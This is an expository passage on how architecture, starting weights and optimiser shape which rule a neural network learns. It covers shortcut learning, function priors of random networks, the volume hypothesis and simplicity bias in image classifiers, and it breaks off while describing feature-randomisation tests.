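# How architecture and optimiser shape the recurring generalisation errors of neural networks

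## How training picks one rule among many that fit the data

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. Engineers collect example inputs with their correct outputs instead of writing the network's rule themselves, and a training procedure adjusts the weights until the network reproduces those outputs. The network is useful only if it also generalises, meaning that it gives correct outputs for inputs that were not among the examples. A finite set of examples almost never determines what those outputs should be, because several rules fit the examples equally well but disagree on other inputs. Training picks one of these rules, and sometimes it is not the one the engineers intended. In a number of well-studied cases, the same unintended rule appears each time somebody repeats the training.

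### A rule on three bits

A function that takes three bits and returns one has eight possible inputs, from 000 to 111. It assigns a 0 or a 1 to each, so there are 2⁸ = 256 such functions. Suppose the intended function is the majority vote, which returns 1 when at least two bits are 1. The training data give the correct output for six inputs: 0 for 000, 001 and 010, and 1 for 101, 110 and 111. The inputs 011 and 100 are missing, and the output for each could be 0 or 1, so 2² = 4 of the 256 functions fit the data perfectly.

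| Function that fits all six examples | Output on 011 | Output on 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Majority of the three bits (intended) | 1 | 0 |
| Copy the first bit | 0 | 1 |
| First bit AND (second OR third) | 0 | 0 |
| First bit OR (second AND third) | 1 | 1 |

More copies of the same six examples would not narrow the choice. "Copy the first bit" has the shortest description of the four rules, but it is wrong on both missing inputs. Whether a learning method picks that rule depends on the method and on what "simple" means, since there are several measures of simplicity and they do not always agree. The ambiguity grows fast with the number of bits. With ten bits there are 1,024 inputs, and correct labels for 1,000 of them still leave 2²⁴ (about 16.8 million) functions that fit.

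### What happens in a training run

The architecture of a network is its fixed form: its layers, the connections between them, and the activation functions that transform the numbers passing through. Once the weights have values, the network computes one particular function. The loss is a number that measures how far the network's outputs are from the correct ones on the training examples. Its gradient is the list of slopes of the loss with respect to each weight, and gradient descent lowers the loss by taking many small steps downhill:

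w ← w − η ∇L(w),

where w stands for the weights, L for the loss and η for the step size, or learning rate. The optimiser is the rule that turns gradients into weight changes. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) applies the formula above to a small random batch of examples at a time, while optimisers such as Adam and Muon transform the gradient before they take the step. A random seed fixes everything that chance would otherwise decide, chiefly the starting weights and the order of the examples. One complete training from one seed is a training run.

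Engineers then test the network on examples kept out of training, which are usually in-distribution, meaning drawn in the same way as the training data. Such a test cannot distinguish between rules that agree on every input the data source produces. If the source in the three-bit example never produces 011 or 100, all four functions score perfectly. Engineers need out-of-distribution inputs, which differ systematically from the training data, to find out which function the network has learned.

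*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) describes a three-layer network trained to tell pictures of stars from moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. At least three rules solve this task: classifying by shape, by location, or by the number of white pixels, since the moons were smaller. The network did well on new pictures with the same layout, but its accuracy fell to chance when the shapes moved to other places, which showed that it had learned to classify by location. A person would have sorted the pictures by shape, but nothing in the training set favours shape over location. Because the network did apply its rule to new pictures, the paper describes such cases as a failure "to generalise in the intended direction". This is usually called misgeneralisation,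 which means learning a rule that fits the training data but departs from the intended rule on new inputs.

### Where a preference can enter

Inductive bias is whatever makes a learning method prefer one rule over others that fit the training data equally well. The idea is older than modern neural networks. Gordon and DesJardins, in a survey, quote Tom Mitchell's 1980 definition, "any basis for choosing one generalization over another" apart from consistency with the examples. Every learning method needs an inductive bias. AISafety.info, which publishes introductory texts on AI safety, gives the example of a person who logs their energy level for a few days, joins the points with straight lines, and extends the outermost lines in both directions. Between the points the lines are quite accurate, and more points make them more accurate. Beyond the points they rise or fall forever, although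 real energy levels go up and down, and logging more points within the same days would not fix this.

The architecture is the most visible source of such a preference in a neural network. A convolutional network applies the same small filter at every position of an image, and Geirhos and colleagues note that this design would have kept the network from using location to tell stars from moons. Smaller changes to the architecture can also alter the preference. *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?* (2025) reports experiments on images made of two tiles, either of which was enough to predict the label. Changing only the activation function shifted the network's reliance from one tile towards the other.

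The starting weights can matter as much as the architecture. Bencomo, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Teasing Apart Architecture and Initial Weights as Sources of Inductive Bias*, trained 430 models of four architectures with meta-learning, which searches for starting weights that let a network quickly learn tasks from a given family. In one family, each task was to learn a simple concept, such as "red and square", from five labelled pictures. Average accuracy ranged from 63.5% to 71.7% across architectures with random starting weights, and from 82.3% to 85.8% with meta-learned ones, so the gap between architectures shrank by more than half. The starting weights may not account for the whole change, because the procedure also learned a step size and direction for each weight, which belong to the optimiser. The acquired preference was also narrow, as every architecture did badly on tasks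 very different from those used in meta-learning.

The optimiser also affects which rule a network learns. Many settings of a network's weights give low loss, and different optimisers can reach different ones. In *Optimizers Qualitatively Alter Solutions And We Should Leverage This*, Pascanu, Lyle and colleagues (2025) trained a small network on handwritten digits two classes at a time, discarding each pair before moving to the next. The network ended up accurate only on the last pair when trained with Adam, but kept some accuracy on earlier pairs when trained with Shampoo, an optimiser that takes into account how a change in one weight alters the gradient on others. Pascanu and colleagues liken these small demonstrations to thought experiments, but the architecture and data were the same in both cases.

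The training objective also affects which rule a network learns. Cross-entropy, the standard loss for classification, depends only on the probability that the network assigns to the correct label. Once one cue yields the correct label with high confidence, the loss and its gradient are close to zero, so further training does little to make the network use other cues. Geirhos and colleagues cite work in which a modified loss forced networks to use all the available information.

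Sources disagree on whether the training data belong in this list. Bencomo and colleagues define inductive bias as the factors other than the data, whereas Geirhos and colleagues count the training data among its components. Both usages are reasonable. The data determine which rules remain open, and that is not a preference of the learning method. But two data sets can leave the same rules open and still lead to different results. For instance, adding a thousand copies of the example 101 would leave the same four three-bit functions open, but that example would dominate the gradients.

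Much of the research on recurring errors tries to tell these sources apart. The basic method is to change one component, hold the rest fixed and see whether the preference survives. Researchers might draw random weights without any training, swap the optimiser, retrain from many seeds or edit the data. *Deep lifts* (2026) lists a series of recent studies devoted to separating the bias of the architecture from that of the optimiser. *Understanding diffusion models requires rethinking (again) generalization* (Marion and Wu, 2026) describes a common division between the two, in which the architecture determines a class of functions and the optimiser selects one function within it. Marion and Wu left architecture out of their own experiments because a controlled comparison is "delicate". Changing the architecture usually also changes the number of weights and the suitable learning rate.

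The line between architecture and optimiser is not entirely sharp. If every weight θ of a network is rewritten as φ³ and φ is trained instead, the gradient with respect to φ is 3φ² times the gradient with respect to θ. Weights near zero therefore hardly move, and training tends towards solutions in which many weights stay there. This looks like a change to the architecture, but Pascanu and colleagues point out that an optimiser can achieve equivalent results on the original network by scaling each update by a power of the weight's size. A claim that the architecture caused an error therefore holds only for a particular pairing of architecture and optimiser, unless someone has also varied the optimiser. Engineers do not yet have a systematic way to choose a design that will favour a given kind of solution. According to *Language Models Can Benefit from Domain-Specific Inductive Biases* (2026),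 matching a training method or architecture to a data set still relies largely on trial and error.

### What a network can express and what training reaches

A function is expressible by an architecture if some setting of the weights computes it, and reachable if training finds such a setting. Often far fewer functions are reachable than expressible. Pascanu and colleagues give the example of recurrent networks, which process a sequence one step at a time and can in theory carry out any computation that a general-purpose computer can. During training, the gradient has to pass back through every step and may shrink towards zero, so gradient descent may lack the signal needed to find the weights for some expressible functions.

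Some functions that a network can express are provably hard for gradient descent to learn. *Benign Loss Landscapes Can Coexist with Worst-Case Hardness* (2026) notes that standard networks can compute parity (whether the number of 1s in the input is odd) with a size that grows only in proportion to the length of the input. It proves that gradient descent cannot learn the class of functions such networks express in a number of steps that grows polynomially with that length. The proof covers gradient descent on the full data, not the stochastic version that engineers mostly use. It is also a worst-case result, so most functions in the class could still be easy to learn.

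Fixing an error requires a different architecture if no setting of the weights computes the intended rule. If such settings exist but training doesn't find them, changing the optimiser, initial weights, objective or data set might be enough.

### The transformer

Most current language models, and many of the networks in which researchers have studied recurring errors, are transformers. A transformer takes in text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and represents each token as a vector, or list of numbers. The basic design does not represent the order of the tokens, so engineers add information about each token's position. A stack of layers then updates the vectors.

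The characteristic operation in each layer is attention, which moves information between positions. From the vector at each position i the layer computes a query qᵢ, a key kᵢ and a value vᵢ. It compares the query at position i with the keys at all positions j and converts the results into weights that are positive and sum to one:

aᵢⱼ = exp(qᵢ·kⱼ/√d) / Σₘ exp(qᵢ·kₘ/√d),

where d is the length of the key vectors. The output at position i is the weighted average Σⱼ aᵢⱼvⱼ. A second component, an ordinary small network, then processes each position separately. Neither component replaces the vector it receives. Each adds its output to it, so that x becomes x + f(x), and this direct path around every component is a residual connection. It lets information, and during training the gradient, pass through many layers with little change.

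Models that generate text also use a causal mask, which sets aᵢⱼ to zero whenever j comes after i, so each position can draw only on itself and earlier positions. Information from the first token can therefore reach every position, while information from the last token can reach only its own. The mask suits the usual training objective, next-token prediction. The model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that actually followed.

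### Errors that return and errors that depend on the seed

McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, ran a large early experiment on how much repeated training runs differ. They took BERT, a transformer already trained on a large body of text, and trained 100 copies of it further to judge whether one sentence follows from another. The runs differed only in the order of the examples and the starting weights of a small final layer. Accuracy on in-distribution examples stayed between 83.6% and 84.8%. On one out-of-distribution test, with questions such as whether "the doctor visited the lawyer" implies "the lawyer visited the doctor", accuracy ranged from 0% to 66%.

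In this experiment, success on the swapped sentences depended on the seed, but all 100 runs got the same 526 of the 9,815 in-distribution examples wrong. Some of those examples arguably have incorrect labels. All 100 runs also started from the same pretrained BERT, so the shared errors may come from that model and are not clear evidence about the architecture or optimiser.

How a network generalises still depends on the random seed. *Fairness Beyond a Single Run* (2026) adapted a speech-recognising language model with six seeds. Across seeds, the error rate differed by at most 0.04 percentage points on speech like that in training, but by 8.57 points on Common Voice, a different collection of recordings. Scale may reduce the effect in language models. In *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025) found that larger models'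 predictions became more similar again across seeds late in training, while smaller models' predictions never did. Even when runs agree, they may not have learned the intended rule.

D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, offer an informal way to interpret such patterns. If the training data conflict with the intended use, for instance because doctors have drawn ink marks around the skin lesions they judged cancerous, identically trained models should all show the same defect. If several rules fit the data, the models should differ from one another. This leaves out the possibility, illustrated by the stars and moons, that several rules fit the data but the inductive bias leads nearly every run to the same wrong one. Such an error looks like one caused by a conflict in the data, although the intended rule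 would have fitted the data just as well.

The difference has practical consequences. When an error depends on the seed, an engineer with a suitable test can train several networks and keep the best, or average their outputs. Neither remedy does much against an error that nearly all runs share, as a standard decomposition from statistics makes clear:

average squared error = bias² + variance.

Bias here means the distance between the average prediction and the correct answer, not inductive bias, and variance is the spread of individual predictions around their average. Suppose that 95 of 100 runs on the three-bit task learn to copy the first bit and 5 learn the majority vote. On the input 011, the correct output is 1 and the average prediction is 0.05. Bias² is then 0.95² = 0.9025, the variance is 0.05 × 0.95 = 0.0475, and the expected squared error is their sum, 0.95. Averaging ten independent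 runs divides the variance by ten but does not change the bias, so the error falls only to about 0.907. If the runs had split evenly between the two rules, the same averaging would have cut the error from 0.5 to 0.275.

In *The Hot Mess of AI*, Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) observed this behaviour in a deployed language model, OpenAI's o4-mini, on difficult science questions. As they averaged more answers to the same question, up to 32, the variance fell in inverse proportion to the number of answers and the bias did not change. They sampled repeatedly from one fixed model rather than retraining it, so the result confirms the arithmetic but does not show how much of a model's error would survive retraining. *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (2025), a study of human-like errors of judgement in language models, did repeat the training, but with only three seeds. The strength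 of these errors varied from seed to seed, and the average over the seeds correlated strongly with the scores of the original fine-tuned model.

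## Randomly sampled networks: what the architecture contributes without training

An architecture can make some functions more likely than others even before training. Researchers measure this bias by repeatedly drawing a network's weights at random and recording the function the network computes. No optimiser is involved, so any pattern comes from the architecture and the distribution of the random weights. To find out how much this bias explains about trained networks, researchers keep only the random draws that fit the training data and compare them with networks trained by gradient descent on the same data.

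### The function prior

The function prior P(f) is the probability that a network with random weights computes the function f. Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2023), in *Do deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor?*, measured it for networks that take seven bits and return one. Such a function assigns an output to each of 2⁷ = 128 inputs, so there are 2¹²⁸ (about 3 × 10³⁸) possible functions. If all of them were equally likely, 100 million random draws would almost certainly never produce the same one twice. The experiment used that many draws, and simple functions came up again and again. Their probabilities were consistent with an upper bound from earlier work:

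P(f) ≲ 2^(−aK(f) + b),

where a and b are constants that do not depend on f, and K(f) is the complexity of f. Ideally K would be the Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that prints the function's table of outputs. No algorithm can compute that length in general, so Mingard and colleagues used a substitute based on Lempel-Ziv compression, which looks for repeated patterns in the string of 128 outputs. A function that always returns 0 scores very low, and a table filled in by coin flips scores close to the maximum. The bound limits how common a complex function can be, but a simple function may still be rare.

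The number of functions roughly doubles with each extra bit of complexity. If the probability of each function, P(f), halves with each extra bit, the two trends cancel, and a random network is about equally likely to compute a function at any level of complexity. Mingard and colleagues found this for networks with small random weights and the tanh activation function, which maps any number to the range −1 to 1. When they made the weights eight times larger, the simplest functions were still about 10²⁵ times more probable than the average function, but this no longer offset the greater number of complex functions, so most of the sampled functions were complex.

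They then trained both versions on 64 of the 128 inputs until they made no training errors, and tested them on the other 64. About 2 × 10¹⁹ functions fit such a training set, and picking one uniformly at random gives chance accuracy. The small-weight network generalised much better when the target function was simple, but both did badly when it was very complex. Over 1,000 runs per target, the function the small-weight network learned most often was typically simpler than the target, while the large-weight network tended to learn more complex functions. However, the size of the starting weights also affects gradient descent, so this comparison alone does not prove that the function prior was responsible.

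A more direct test is to predict the trained networks from the prior. If S is the training set, Bayes' rule gives

P(f | S) = P(f) / P(S)

for every function that fits S, and zero for every other function. P(S) is the total prior probability of all the functions that fit. Take the three-bit task described earlier, and suppose that random networks compute "copy the first bit" 4% of the time, the majority vote 1% of the time, and the two other fitting rules 0.5% each. Then P(S) is 6%, and copying the first bit has a probability of 4/6, or 67%, after conditioning on the data. The intended rule has only 17%. The six examples rule out 252 functions, but they leave the ratios between the remaining four exactly as the architecture set them.

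Mingard and colleagues could not do this calculation for every function of seven bits, so they grouped functions by complexity. A function that is wrong on a fraction ε of inputs fits m random training examples with probability about (1 − ε)^m. For each level of complexity, they averaged this probability over the best functions and multiplied it by the prior probability of that level. The result reproduced the main trends in what networks learned when trained with a variant of SGD, for both weight sizes and for targets of different complexity. The method is approximate, and seven-bit functions are a very small test case.

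The prior also gives a rough bound on the test error, ε ≲ ln(1/P(S))/m. If random weights fit 64 examples with probability 2⁻¹⁶, the error should be at most about 17%. A learner with no preference fits them with probability 2⁻⁶⁴, which gives a bound of 69%, higher than the error from guessing and therefore no guarantee. The bound depends on how probable the data are under the architecture, and the number of weights does not appear in it.

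### Measures of simplicity and the components that carry the bias

Compressibility is only one way to measure simplicity. Teney, Nicolicioiu and colleagues (2024), in *Neural Redshift*, compared it with two others. They evaluated random networks on a regular grid of inputs, which for a network with two inputs gives a greyscale picture of its function. Fourier analysis splits this picture into waves, and their measure is the average frequency k weighted by the strength f̃(k) of each wave:

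C(f) = Σₖ k f̃(k) / Σₖ f̃(k).

A gentle slope scores low on the frequency measure, while a fine checkerboard scores high. The measure of polynomial order works the same way but uses polynomials of increasing order instead of waves. The compressibility measure is the size of the dictionary that Lempel-Ziv compression builds from the grid of outputs.

The three measures gave closely matching results on these random networks, but they can differ for a particular function. Parity has a very short program, so its Kolmogorov complexity is low, but flipping any single input bit changes its output, so its frequency is as high as possible for a function of bits. Whether the claim that networks favour simple functions implies that they favour parity therefore depends on the measure.

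Teney and colleagues found that almost all random networks with ReLU activations compute functions that are simple by these measures. ReLU returns its input if positive and zero otherwise. The researchers then changed one component of the networks at a time.

| Component or setting | Effect on the complexity of random networks |
|---|---|
| ReLU | Keeps it low at any depth and weight size |
| Tanh, Gaussian and sine activations | Let it rise steeply with depth and weight size |
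| Residual connections | Hold it near the lowest level for every activation tested |
| Layer normalisation | Removes the effect of weight size |
| Multiplying internal signals together, as in gating | Raises it, even with ReLU |
| Width | None |

Multiplying all the weights and biases of a ReLU layer by a positive constant multiplies its outputs by the same constant, which does not change the function's shape. Larger weights push tanh into its flat regions, turning a gentle slope into something close to a step, and stacking layers of steps produces intricate patterns. Residual connections let signals bypass the activation functions, so depth adds less complexity. Layer normalisation shifts and rescales the signals in each layer to have mean zero and variance one, which cancels any change in the overall size of the weights.

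Transformers combine several of these components, and random transformers also produced sequences of low complexity. But Teney and colleagues reject the idea that a simplicity bias is inherent to neural networks. They built a network whose weights directly set the strength of each Fourier wave, and it had no preference for low frequencies. Mingard and colleagues' results for tanh networks with large weights also support this view. A ReLU network can compute complex functions despite its bias, but they need finely adjusted weights that random sampling is very unlikely to find, though gradient descent may.

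### Learning new activation functions

If much of the bias comes from activation functions, changing them should change what a network learns. *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?*, the source of the two-tile experiment described earlier, tested this on more than 20 data sets. The method builds the activation function from straight segments joining about 50 adjustable points. An inner loop trains a network with the activation fixed, then an outer loop moves the points to reduce the error on held-out examples. The process repeats with new starting weights so that the activation cannot adapt to one network.

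The learned activations were barely better than ReLU at classifying images. A search that started from ReLU ended at a curve very similar to GELU, a widely used smooth version of ReLU. When the network had to output the digit in a picture as a number instead of choosing among ten classes, the learned activations clearly raised accuracy, and the more accurate networks computed more complex functions. On 16 spreadsheet-style data sets, standard ReLU networks generally did worse than decision trees, and learned activations closed the gap. The correct output for such data often changes abruptly, for example between one day of the week and the next, and a bias towards smooth functions makes these changes hard to learn.

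Transformers show a similar pattern. Teney, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Transformers Really Do It All?*, replaced the activation functions and the softmax in attention with learned functions, froze those functions, and retrained the networks from scratch. Training converged two to three times faster on four-digit addition and nested modular arithmetic, and the large differences between random seeds disappeared on some tasks. A standard transformer failed completely at copying sequences longer than those seen in training. A known alternative position encoding helped, and adding learned functions helped further but did not solve the problem.

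These gains rarely carried over from one algorithmic task to another. Functions tuned for addition helped with addition of reversed numbers, but many other combinations did worse than a standard transformer. *Language Models Can Benefit from Domain-Specific Inductive Biases* repeated the exercise on seven data sets of ordinary text, computer code and mathematics, with more than 6,000 models of 40 to 120 million weights. Only 128 numbers, which describe the two learned functions, passed from the tuning stage to the final training. Functions tuned on natural language mostly worked well on code and matched the standard ones on mathematics. Those tuned on mathematics did worse than the standard ones on language and code, and most did not even transfer well between types of mathematical question. In models trained on all 56 types at once, tuning raised accuracy by 1.3%, against 3.5% to 7.5% in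 models trained on a single type. A common bias therefore seems workable for language and code, but it gives lower accuracy than a specialised one on narrow algorithmic problems. Nobody knows yet whether the gap would be the same in larger models.

This work provides weaker evidence about the function prior than the random-weight experiments do. The search selects activations that do well under gradient descent, so a learned activation may help by making good solutions easier to reach rather than more common among random networks. *Language Models Can Benefit from Domain-Specific Inductive Biases* partly supports this explanation, since its tuned models converged faster and depended less on lowering the learning rate late in training.

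### The volume hypothesis and guess-and-check

The volume hypothesis is that weights that generalise well occupy most of the volume of weight space that fits the training data. If it is true, any method that finds fitting weights without favouring those that generalise badly should generalise, and the particular biases of gradient descent matter little. The most direct test is guess-and-check, which draws random weights until a draw fits every training example. This samples from the function prior conditioned on the training data.

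Chiang and colleagues proposed the hypothesis in 2022 and reported that guess-and-check generalised about as well as SGD. Peleg and Hein (2024), in *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture*, attributed part of that result to the starting weights used for SGD. They trained 2,000 small convolutional networks to distinguish the handwritten digits 0 and 7, using 16 training examples. When they drew the starting weights uniformly between −1 and 1, as Chiang and colleagues had done, SGD reached 83.6% test accuracy and guess-and-check 82.8%. Weights that large produce very confident outputs, so SGD stops improving the network almost as soon as it classifies the training examples correctly. With standard, smaller starting weights, SGD reached 96.3%. The accuracy of guess-and-check hardly changed, because the scale of each layer in their ReLU networks affects only the confidence of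 an answer.

Peleg and Hein also found that increasing width improved the results of SGD but not of guess-and-check, which suggests that the benefit of width comes from the optimiser. Increasing depth made both methods worse, so Peleg and Hein attributed the effect of depth to the architecture.

Guess-and-check is only practical with very little data. A function that assigns two labels at random fits n examples with probability 2⁻ⁿ, which for 32 examples means about four billion guesses per success. Random networks may need more or fewer guesses, but the number still grows very quickly with n. In 2026 Yang and colleagues avoided this problem with a method from molecular simulation that estimates how common networks are at each level of training loss and test performance. They used much larger training sets, and in many of their models most networks with low training loss generalised as well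 as or better than networks trained with carefully tuned SGD. In one example, the advantage over SGD disappeared when the network was wide enough.

### Counting networks by training and test accuracy

Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko (2026) suspected that the size of the training set explained the disagreement. In *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis*, they studied training sets of 30, 300 and 600 images, sizes between those of the earlier experiments. The images came from MNIST (handwritten digits) and Fashion-MNIST (pictures of clothing). Every weight in their networks was either +1 or −1. The base model had one convolutional layer, two further layers and 75,958 weights, so there were 2^75,958 possible networks.

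Their aim was to estimate g(A, Q), the number of these networks that classify A training images and Q test images correctly. If there are D training images, the networks with A = D fit the data perfectly. Nearly all of them have a test accuracy close to the value of Q at which g(D, Q) is largest, so that value is what guess-and-check would give if anyone could afford to run it. The Wang–Landau algorithm, which physicists developed to count the states of a material at each energy, estimates g with a random walk:

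1. Set every estimate g(A, Q) to 1 and choose an update factor f, initially e ≈ 2.718.
2. Flip a few randomly chosen weights, typically three to nine, and compute the new accuracies A′ and Q′.
3. Accept the change with probability min(1, g(A, Q)/g(A′, Q′)).
4. Multiply the estimate for the current pair of accuracies by f, and record a visit to it.
5. Once the visits are spread almost evenly over all pairs, replace f with √f, clear the record of visits and continue. Stop when ln f has fallen to 2⁻¹⁷.

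A walk that accepted every change would spend nearly all its time among the most common kinds of network. The rule in step 3 makes the walk less likely to enter a pair of accuracies if that pair has a higher current estimated count. Visits even out across the pairs only when the estimates are proportional to the true counts, which lets the algorithm measure regions too rare for ordinary sampling.

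To save time, Pakman and colleagues ran several walks on overlapping ranges of accuracy and swapped networks between them. They considered only networks with at most five training errors and a test accuracy within a ten-percentage-point range around the peak. Even so, the runs with 300 or 600 images each took 274 to 645 hours. The results for the base model on MNIST were as follows.

| Training images | Random sampling | Full-batch training | Mini-batch training |
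|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 28.5% | 58.7% | 55.9% |
| 300 | 66.6% | 83.2% | 78.3% |
| 600 | 75.0% | 88.5% | 81.7% |

Full-batch training computes each gradient from all the training images instead of a random batch. Its advantage over randomly sampled networks shrank from 30.2 to 13.5 percentage points, and the advantage of mini-batch training shrank from 27.4 to 6.7. Pakman and colleagues conclude that the optimiser's bias is essential when data are scarce, while the architecture matters more as data accumulate. This would explain why Peleg and Hein, who used at most 32 examples, found a large advantage for SGD and Yang and colleagues did not.

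Gradient training's advantage over random sampling shrank between 30 and 300 images in all twelve comparisons, which covered three architectures, two data sets and two ways of training. Between 300 and 600 images it grew in four of them, and at 600 images gradient training was still ahead in all twelve, by 5.4 to 13.5 points. The trend also depends on how the advantage is measured. On the base model, random sampling made 1.7 times as many test errors as full-batch training with 30 images and 2.2 times as many with 600, so by this measure the advantage of full-batch training grew. For mini-batch training the ratio fell from 1.6 to 1.4. The results therefore make it plausible that the two methods converge, but they do not establish that the methods would perform equally well with more data.

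As the training set grew, test accuracy varied less among random networks that fit the training data perfectly, in every architecture and data set. Networks with equal accuracy can still be wrong about different images.

Networks with binary weights may behave differently from ordinary ones, and the experiment used only small, simple networks and images. The gradient training used the Adam optimiser with BinaryConnect, which stores real-valued weights and converts them to ±1 to compute outputs. The experiment thus compares random sampling with Adam, although the paper labels the Adam results as gradient descent and SGD. All the test images were in-distribution, so the results do not show whether random sampling and gradient training lead to the same rule.

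Pakman and colleagues also object to the volume hypothesis on conceptual grounds, arguing that no region of weight space generalises well in itself because generalisation depends on the target. When the target happens to be simple for the architecture, good solutions take up a large volume, which they attribute to simplicity bias. By the same logic, an unintended rule would take up more of the space than the intended one if it were simpler. Image classifiers that rely on the easiest cue may be examples, although the optimiser can also contribute to that reliance.

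### What theory proves about wide and deep networks

*Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?* (Alexander, Ran-Milo and colleagues, 2025) proves that the volume hypothesis fails in one setting and holds in another. The task is to recover a table of numbers, W, from measurements that are each a weighted sum of its entries. There are fewer measurements than entries, but they can be enough to determine W because it has low rank, meaning that its rows are combinations of a few basic rows. The learner builds W as a product of weight matrices, W = W_d ⋯ W₂W₁, optionally with an activation function after each multiplication except the last. This matrix factorisation is a standard simplified model of a d-layer neural network.

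For linear, tanh and other anti-symmetric activations, they showed that as the width k grows, the probability that a fitting solution found by guess-and-check also generalises approaches the probability for random weights that ignore the data. With Gaussian weights, the difference shrinks at least as fast as 1/√k. In a wide factorisation, each entry of W is a sum of many random terms, and in the limit the entries behave like independent Gaussian numbers. Fitting the measurements then gives no information about the parts of the table they did not cover. By an earlier theorem, gradient descent from small starting weights does recover the table in the linear two-layer case, so the optimiser is provably necessary there.

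Depth has the opposite effect. A product of many random matrices is close to a matrix of rank one, in which every row is a multiple of a single row. If the true table has rank one, the probability that guess-and-check fails falls in proportion to 1/d, where d is the depth. Experiments on five-by-five tables with 15 measurements agreed with both results, including for a ReLU-like activation function that the proofs do not cover.

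These proofs depend on strong assumptions. The result on width assumes a fixed requirement for how closely the learner must fit the data, so a stricter requirement might still let guess-and-check generalise at a given width. The result on depth requires a linear network, a rank-one table and random weights rescaled so that their product has a fixed size. The conclusion about width also may not hold for image classifiers. When Pakman and colleagues doubled the width of the main layer from 64 to 128, random sampling improved in five of six comparisons and was almost unchanged in the sixth.

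A more favourable result for the architecture comes from *Deep lifts* (2026), which deals with deep ReLU networks and ordinary continuous weights. Madhow and Wang consider a network of width W and depth D whose weights are drawn uniformly from all those that fit n training examples. They assume that a smaller network, of width w and depth d, can explain the data. Up to logarithmic factors and constants, the large network's error is then at most about

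wdWD / n.

The proof counts the ways to embed the small network in the large one. Some units of the large network copy the small network. The rest receive strongly negative biases, so ReLU sets their outputs to exactly zero and their outgoing weights can take any value without affecting the result. Given enough examples, there are so many of these free weights that the copies of the small network fill a much larger volume than the networks that fit the examples but generalise badly.

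If the small network has width 5 and depth 3, and the large one has width 100 and depth 10, the large network has 90,000 weights between its hidden layers, but wdWD is only 15,000. Allowing for the omitted factors, the bound becomes informative once n is well above 15,000. Most earlier proofs of this kind required discrete weights and error-free labels. Madhow and Wang also allow up to m wrong labels. The bound then becomes about W(wD + m)d/n, so the network can still generalise if wrong labels are rare enough.

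This is compatible with the failure that Alexander and colleagues proved for wide factorisations. The bound in *Deep lifts* grows with W, so for a fixed number of examples it gives no guarantee once the network is wide enough. Its argument also relies on ReLU units that output exactly zero, which linear and tanh units do not do over a range of inputs. Both results concern idealised learners that nobody could run on a realistic network. They show that the architecture can be enough for good generalisation in some settings and not in others, but not which of these settings a practical network resembles.

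### Whether trained networks retain the effect of their starting weights

The function prior describes networks at the start of training, so its practical importance depends on how much of the starting point survives training. In *Do Deep Networks Forget Initialization?*, Das, Beneventano and colleagues (2026) varied the scale of the starting weights from 0.1 to 2.5 and measured how much the trained network's test accuracy changed. They trained residual networks on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, with ten seeds for each setting.

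With SGD, a low learning rate and batches of 128 images, a nine-layer network reached at least 99.5% training accuracy at every scale, but its test accuracy fell from 85.0% at the smallest scale to 58.6% at the largest. Training for 5,000 passes through the data instead of 300 left this difference almost unchanged. Adam and Muon reduced it to about four points under the same conditions. SGD could remove it with a higher learning rate and enough weight decay. A standard well-tuned recipe that combined these two changes with momentum and randomly altered copies of the images brought the difference to zero and gave the highest accuracy in the study, 94.2%.

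This can happen in a model with two weights, a and b, that predicts abx and has squared loss (abx − y)². Under gradient descent with very small steps, a changes at the rate −bg and b at the rate −ag, where g = 2x(abx − y). The difference a² − b² changes at the rate −2abg + 2abg = 0, so it keeps its starting value however long training lasts. Weight decay of strength λ adds −λa and −λb to the two rates, and the difference shrinks as e^(−2λt). Larger steps and Adam's rescaling of the gradient also change the difference, which fits the finding that the number of passes through the data mattered less than the learning rate and the weight decay.

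Das and colleagues infer that the preference for simple functions that matters in practice comes from training and not from the random network, but their evidence supports a narrower claim. They varied only the scale of the starting weights, and their networks used batch normalisation, which rescales the signals in each layer much as layer normalisation does. Multiplying the starting weights of such a network by a constant should barely change the function it computes. The function prior was therefore probably similar at every scale, and the large differences under SGD more likely arose because the size of the weights altered the optimiser's steps. Every run also used the same architecture, so training that erases the starting scale may still favour functions that take up a large share of the weight space.

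## Image classifiers that rely on the easiest cue

Most photographs contain more than one cue to what they show. A classifier could tell swans from bears by colour, which fails on polar bears, or by shape, which almost always works but requires a more complicated rule. A spurious feature is a cue that predicts the label in training but not in the setting where people use the network. Image classifiers often rely on spurious features even when the same pictures contain a more dependable cue.

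### One simple feature against many complex ones

Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020), in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, built data sets in which they controlled how simple each cue was. In their synthetic data, every feature is a single number. A linear feature lies between 0.1 and 1 for one class and between −1 and −0.1 for the other, so one threshold separates them. For a "5-slab" feature, the classes alternate across five separate intervals, so a classifier needs four thresholds. They measured a feature's simplicity by the smallest number of linear pieces in a decision boundary that classifies perfectly from that feature alone, which is a narrower notion than the measures for whole functions described earlier. The standard version had one linear feature and 49 5-slab features, each of which was enough to predict every label.

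They also made an image version, MNIST-CIFAR, by placing a handwritten digit from MNIST above a small photograph from CIFAR-10. One class always pairs the digit 0 with a car, and the other always pairs the digit 1 with a truck. The digit is the simple feature, and the photograph is the complex one.

Shah and colleagues randomised features to find out which ones a trained network used. They replaced a feature in every test example with the same feature from another example drawn at random, and left the label and everything else unchanged. The feature still takes realistic values but has no connection with the label. If accuracy drops to 50%, the network depends entirely on that feature, and if accuracy does not change, the network does not use it. They also reported the AUC, which measures how well the network's scores rank one class above the other. It is 1.0 for a perfect ranking and 0.5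 for a random one.

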